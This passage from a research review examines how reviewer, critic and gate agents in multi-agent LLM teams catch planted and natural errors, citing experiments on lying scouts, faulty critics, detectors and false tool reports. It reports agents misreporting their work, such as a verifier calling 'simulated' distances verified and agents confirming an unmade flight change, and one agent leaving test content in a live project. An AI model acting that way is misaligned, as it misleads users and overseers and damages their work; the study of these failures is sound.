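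Checking can also damage the work. After a gate told one agent running on Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck, the agent put test content into the live version of a project and left it there. It failed a task that the same model had solved without the reminder. The critics can't edit the work, so they can't cause this kind of accident themselves. The Inspector can edit it, and when no error was planted, it lowered Camel's score by 1.2 points, about two problems.

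A check also needs the power to stop the work. In one series of gates that differed only in wording, asking agents to inspect the changes brought gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two sets of tasks, while rejecting the work outright brought gains of 4.0 and 5.3. After a rejection worded as if it came from a user, the agents typically took 12 to 19 further steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect. Xie and colleagues had found the same with messages between agents, where a layer that detected false statements but let them through hardly protected the team. However, a rejection without findings leaves the agent to search for the problem itself, which explains why these gates cost so much more than a critic.

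A reviewer must check work before other agents build on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's series, the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of its requests when no earlier request was failing and 78.1% when three or more were. This is partly because harder requests tend to come together, but across the models, the failure rate for the same requests was 9 to 19 percentage points lower when the agents started from the developers' correct code.

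Once an agent had repaired a miss, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been correct from the start. Who wrote the earlier code hardly mattered. On average, the models did only 1 point worse on correct code by agents than on correct code by the developers. Checking early also leaves time for repairs. One of Zhang and colleagues' critics confirmed a real fault in GLM-5.2's work, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed it.

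A reviewer can itself be the faulty agent. AgentVerse's critic worked normally in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, but in a small extra test on the 50 arithmetic questions they made two agents faulty at once. When they edited only the solver's messages, the score fell from 28% to 20%. Editing the critic's messages as well lowered it to 14%, and editing the planner's instead of the critic's lowered it to 12%. When they rewrote the agents' roles instead, the score was 16% with a faulty solver alone, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% with a faulty solver and planner. Adding a faulty critic therefore led to one to three more wrong answers, while adding a faulty planner led to four to seven more. A working critic apparently prevented few wrong answers, though with 50 questions this is only a hint.

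### The price of suspicion

Instructions that make agents more suspicious are easy to write, and the Challenger did little harm to teams that wrote short programs. Suspicion could do more harm when the message that stands out is correct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two experiments that measured how agents handle liars and lone dissenters.

In the first, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It depended on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. The overlap made the lies detectable, because a false report would eventually contradict the honest ones. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of routing decisions fell to 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while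 Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

The second experiment used hidden profiles, a kind of task from research on human groups. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to single agents should have led them to the right one.

A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, with 400 runs for each model. Majority voting protects a team against one faulty agent, but here it helped the majority override the agent that was right.

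Anthropic's researchers expect that a general increase in scepticism would cure listeners of believing liars but make groups more likely to ignore a dissenter's evidence, because the first failure comes from too much trust and the second from too little. They infer this from two separate experiments. They didn't make any group more sceptical and then count how many correct dissenters it ignored.

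Their results also show that one model can do well at both, since Mythos 5 had the highest accuracy with the lying scout and in the hidden-profile groups. It may have been better at telling which source to trust, which is a different skill from doubting everyone. The researchers make a similar point when they write that human trust is conditional. People rely on reputation, for example, and courts discount witnesses who have something to gain but still hear a lone witness.

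The Challenger tells every agent to suspect every message, which comes close to the general increase in suspicion that worries Anthropic. A programming team can often settle a false accusation by running the code, but the hidden-profile groups had no such test. In those groups, the private fact that contradicted what everybody else knew was the most likely to look like sabotage. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Anthropic tested the warning on a group in which the dissenter was right.

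## Whether planted errors behave like the errors agents make by themselves

In the experiments on reviewers, checks recovered most of the losses from planted bugs but prevented at most about a fifth of the agents' own failures. The models and tasks also differed, so this gap alone doesn't prove that planted errors are easier to catch. But if they are, or if they spread differently, experiments that rely on them may misrepresent how teams fail in ordinary use.

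### Team structures with nothing planted

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures without planting anything. They ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All designs had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget:

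- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents, usually three, work on the task without exchanging messages, and a final step joins their outputs.
- In a centralized team, a hub hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, fully connected agents debate for several rounds.
- A hybrid team is a centralized team whose workers can also write to each other.

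Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a centralized team limits this to 4.4 times. These figures don't measure how often teams fail, though they seem to show that natural errors do far more damage without a supervisor.

For that, Kim and colleagues use a second measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

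where P is the share of tasks solved. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The next table works it out for each benchmark from their average scores. A value below 1 means that the team failed less often than one agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks solved by a single agent | Failure ratio, independent agents | Failure ratio, centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
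| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Workbench (office work) | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

The ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's was 1.9 for independent agents on PlanCraft (83.0% / 43.2%) and 0.57 for the centralized team on Finance Agent (36.9% / 65.1%). Averaged over the six benchmarks, the failure rates are 54.5% for a single agent, 62.0% for independent agents and 56.1% for the centralized team, so the ratios are 1.14 and 1.03. On these averages, even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.545, or 1.8, so no team could have come near 17.2.

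Kim and colleagues define the larger figures as the extra computation that arises when agents fail to coordinate, which they estimate from the tokens in their run logs. The section they cite for the method reports the values but gives no formula. The definition also fits the values badly. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. These agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, the smallest increase of the four teams, yet they have the highest figure, 17.2. Elsewhere in the paper, 17.2 stands for mistakes that reach the final output unchecked, which is a different quantity.

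The figures explain little about success either. Each design has one figure for all six benchmarks, so that figure can't explain why the centralized team did well on Finance Agent and badly on PlanCraft. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the figure did not help predict a team's success once the model included the team's other properties. They conclude that inefficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does.

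The first version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks in 2026, but the larger figures, 17.2 and 4.4, probably predate them. The revised paper lists these figures beside success rates that match the averages for the original four benchmarks. For a single agent, the listed rate is 46.6%, while the average across all six is 45.5%.

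The independent team is also an unusually weak design. Its last step combines the three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing removes an individual mistake. Kim and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Each agent also gets a smaller budget than a single agent would, because the total is fixed.

Even the failure ratio reflects more than the spread of errors. On PlanCraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used up its budget on messages, so it could fail without any agent misleading another. On Finance Agent, dividing the work helped because one agent could read the news while another searched company filings.

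Kim and colleagues' count of factual errors comes closer to what the planted-error experiments measure. Independent agents had a factual error rate 4.6% above the single agent's, while teams with a hub or a debate reduced the rate by 22.7% on average. Connected teams therefore seem to filter out some natural errors, but the effect is modest compared with the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

### Where natural errors start

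Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in which nobody had provoked the failure. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams failed to answer general research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, where the error came from, and whether anything contradicted it before the run ended.

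The table shows where these errors come from and which planted error from the experiments above most resembles each one, though the match is often loose.

| Origin of the error | Runs | Closest planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision although the agent had enough information | 40 | rewritten role |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 | edited message or seeded claim |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | incomplete message |
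| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | corrupted task |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | server error or garbled reply |
| Defective task description | 4 | vague or contradictory task |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | false entry in a shared database |

About two thirds of the errors were an agent's own bad choices or inventions. Rewriting an agent's role also produces such errors, but the other agents in the experiment have normal instructions and might never have made the mistake themselves. In an ordinary team, the other agents often run on the same model with similar instructions, so they may well find the bad choice reasonable.

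Natural errors can also occur together. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, causally unrelated error contributed to the failure, so a reviewer who caught one would still have faced the other.

In 68 runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the contradiction. In 41 of those 60, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

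These shares describe failed runs only. Teams that used the evidence to correct themselves probably succeeded, which would exclude their runs from the sample. The 88% therefore doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence in general.

Agents, tools or verifiers flagged a problem in 29 runs, and teams responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

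In 44 runs, an agent checked the work and wrongly approved it. The errors originated in 16 wrong decisions, 16 inventions, 6 faulty handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. To catch them, the checker would have had to look in different places, such as the source of a claimed fact, the current state of a web page, or the user's original request. A reviewer that finds an altered line in a short program hasn't shown that it can check any of these.

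No human has yet checked a sample of Claude's records, but Who&When includes human labels for the step that decided each failure. The step where Claude marked the error as starting was within one step of that label in 59% of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. Wang and colleagues expected it to be earlier in many runs, because an error can be in a plan for some time before it leads an agent to make the decisive mistake.

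### Whether the agent could have known better

Wang and colleagues counted a contradiction if it appeared at any time before the failure. Only 32 of the 95 runs already contained a contradiction when the error entered. In the other runs with a contradiction, the agents may have relied on the error before anything contradicted it.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that a planted fault shows that an agent trusted something despite evidence against it only if the agent could see that evidence before it first used the false fact. They tested single agents with tools, not teams, in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, but the same question arises when the false fact comes from another agent instead of a tool.

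In one of their cases, a customer asks to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the researchers have blocked the change. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and checks the booking only afterwards. Another sees the unchanged booking first but still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both agents accept the false report, but only the second has already seen evidence against it.

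He and colleagues planted four faults. Besides the blocked update, they moved the return date of a trip earlier, changed the recorded payment type, and swapped an option of an ordered product, such as its colour. They kept only cases in which an agent could have found the contradiction in time through the normal tools, from a source at least as authoritative as the false statement.

The study includes 1,191 faulted runs on two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The next table uses one run for each combination of case and model, and splits adoption by when the contrary evidence became visible.

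| Planted fault | Adopted, all runs | Adopted, evidence visible before first use | Adopted, evidence later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 | no such runs |
| Payment type changed | 89 of 150 | 89 of 150 | no such runs |
| Product option swapped | 47 of 58 | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 |
| Booking update blocked | 101 of 141 | 17 of 57 | 84 of 84 |

For the blocked update, the adoption rate is 72% overall but 30% in the runs where the agent had seen the unchanged booking in time. The other 84 adoptions came from agents that hadn't looked for a contradiction, not from agents that had ignored one. Failing to check is also a weakness, but the remedy is a rule to check the booking after each change, not a more sceptical agent.

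Agents can miss an error even when the evidence of it is visible. When the researchers moved the return date to before the outbound flight, the same record still showed that flight, but every agent adopted the impossible date.

The same fault also tested different things in different models. GPT-5.6 Luna had seen the unchanged booking before its first use in all 29 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of 30. Separately, He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and runs with adoption rose from 76 to all 115. A small change to the tools can therefore greatly change the adoption rate even when the fault, the models and the task stay the same.

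The adoption rates in earlier sections can't be compared as if they all measured gullibility, because the agents had different evidence available. Xie and colleagues' agents apparently had no source that contradicted the outdated notice, which puts their runs in the last column of the table, where adoption was almost universal. NetSafe's agents had only each other's word, which probably doesn't count as evidence by He and colleagues' standard. Huang and colleagues' coding teams had both the task description and the program, so a missed bug there comes closer to misplaced trust.

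Such timing is hard to establish automatically. He and colleagues had people label 120 runs and then asked language models to do the same. One model, which was told which fact was false, found the exact point where the agent first relied on it in 49% of the runs where the agent adopted it. The model also judged 20 runs without adoption and wrongly reported adoption in 16 of them. Wang and colleagues' records call for caution because they were also produced by a language model, Claude, although it had different instructions and a coarser question.

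### Detectors trained on planted errors

If planted errors resemble natural ones, a detector that learns from planted errors should also work on natural ones. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large training set on this assumption in *AEGIS*. They started from runs in which teams of GPT-4o-mini agents had solved a task. A language model then altered what one or more agents read or wrote to introduce one of 14 types of error, which other researchers had derived from more than 150 natural failures. Kong and colleagues kept only the runs that now failed, which gave them 9,533 failures in which they knew which agents were at fault.

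They trained several open models to name the faulty agents, using supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good ones. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on Who&When, whose failures occurred naturally. The table gives F1 scores before and after training. F1 combines the share of accused agents that were at fault with the share of faulty agents that the model found, and 100 is a perfect score.

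| Model | Training | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | supervised | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | reinforcement | 35.8 → 49.7 | 49.9 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | supervised | 21.3 → 64.8 | 27.8 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | reinforcement | 34.6 → 36.1 | 37.9 → 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 42.0 | 55.6 |

All four models that Kong and colleagues trained on planted errors also improved on natural errors, so the two kinds must have something in common. Kong and colleagues conclude that this training generalises well, but three of the four models gained far more on planted errors. Qwen2.5-14B with supervised training gained 40.7 points on planted errors and only 1.2 on natural ones. After training, it beat every untrained model on planted errors by more than 30 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and several others still did better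 on natural errors. With supervised training, scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then declined, while scores on planted errors kept rising. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the style of their synthetic data.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B is the exception, gaining 15.2 points on natural errors but only 1.5 on planted ones. Reinforcement learning may have taught it mainly to finish its answer in the required format, since Kong and colleagues report that early in training its long reasoning often cut the answer off.

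Who&When is also an imperfect test. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of its 184 runs, no agent had produced the final answer. A content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed its own answer. In 21 of these runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator. A detector can lose points on such runs for reasons unrelated to planted errors. Who&When also includes teams built with a framework that Kong and colleagues did not use for training.

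A more basic difference is that planted and natural errors tend to occur on different tasks. Kong and colleagues planted errors only in runs that the team had already got right, and the clean-conditional loss in Zhou and colleagues' experiments has the same restriction. This makes it easy to attribute the damage to the planted error, but it also means that the other agents were able to solve the task and could in principle repair the error. Natural failures are more common on tasks the team finds hard, where the other agents may be no more able to solve them than the one that erred. This is probably part of the reason reviewers do well on planted bugs but only modestly on agents' own mistakes.

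The keep-only-failures rule also keeps errors that a team repaired, or that did no harm, out of the training set. Researchers can therefore use the set to train a detector to recognize damaging errors, but not to find out which team structures recover best.

*DataTrace* (2026) directly compares planted faults with real incidents, using agents that look for the cause of faults in data pipelines. GPT-5 named the right cause first in 43% of runs with planted faults and in 70% of runs on real incidents. GPT-5 mini did so in 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini in 11% and 10%. So planted faults aren't always easier to diagnose. The two sets had no type of fault in common. Nearly all the real incidents came from wrong logic that caused no error message, while the planted faults included structural damage, some of it with obvious symptoms.

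The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is encouraging for studies that use planted faults to compare models, but three models and ten real incidents are weak evidence. The ranking of team structures may be less stable, since it depended on the kind of planted error in Huang and colleagues' experiments.
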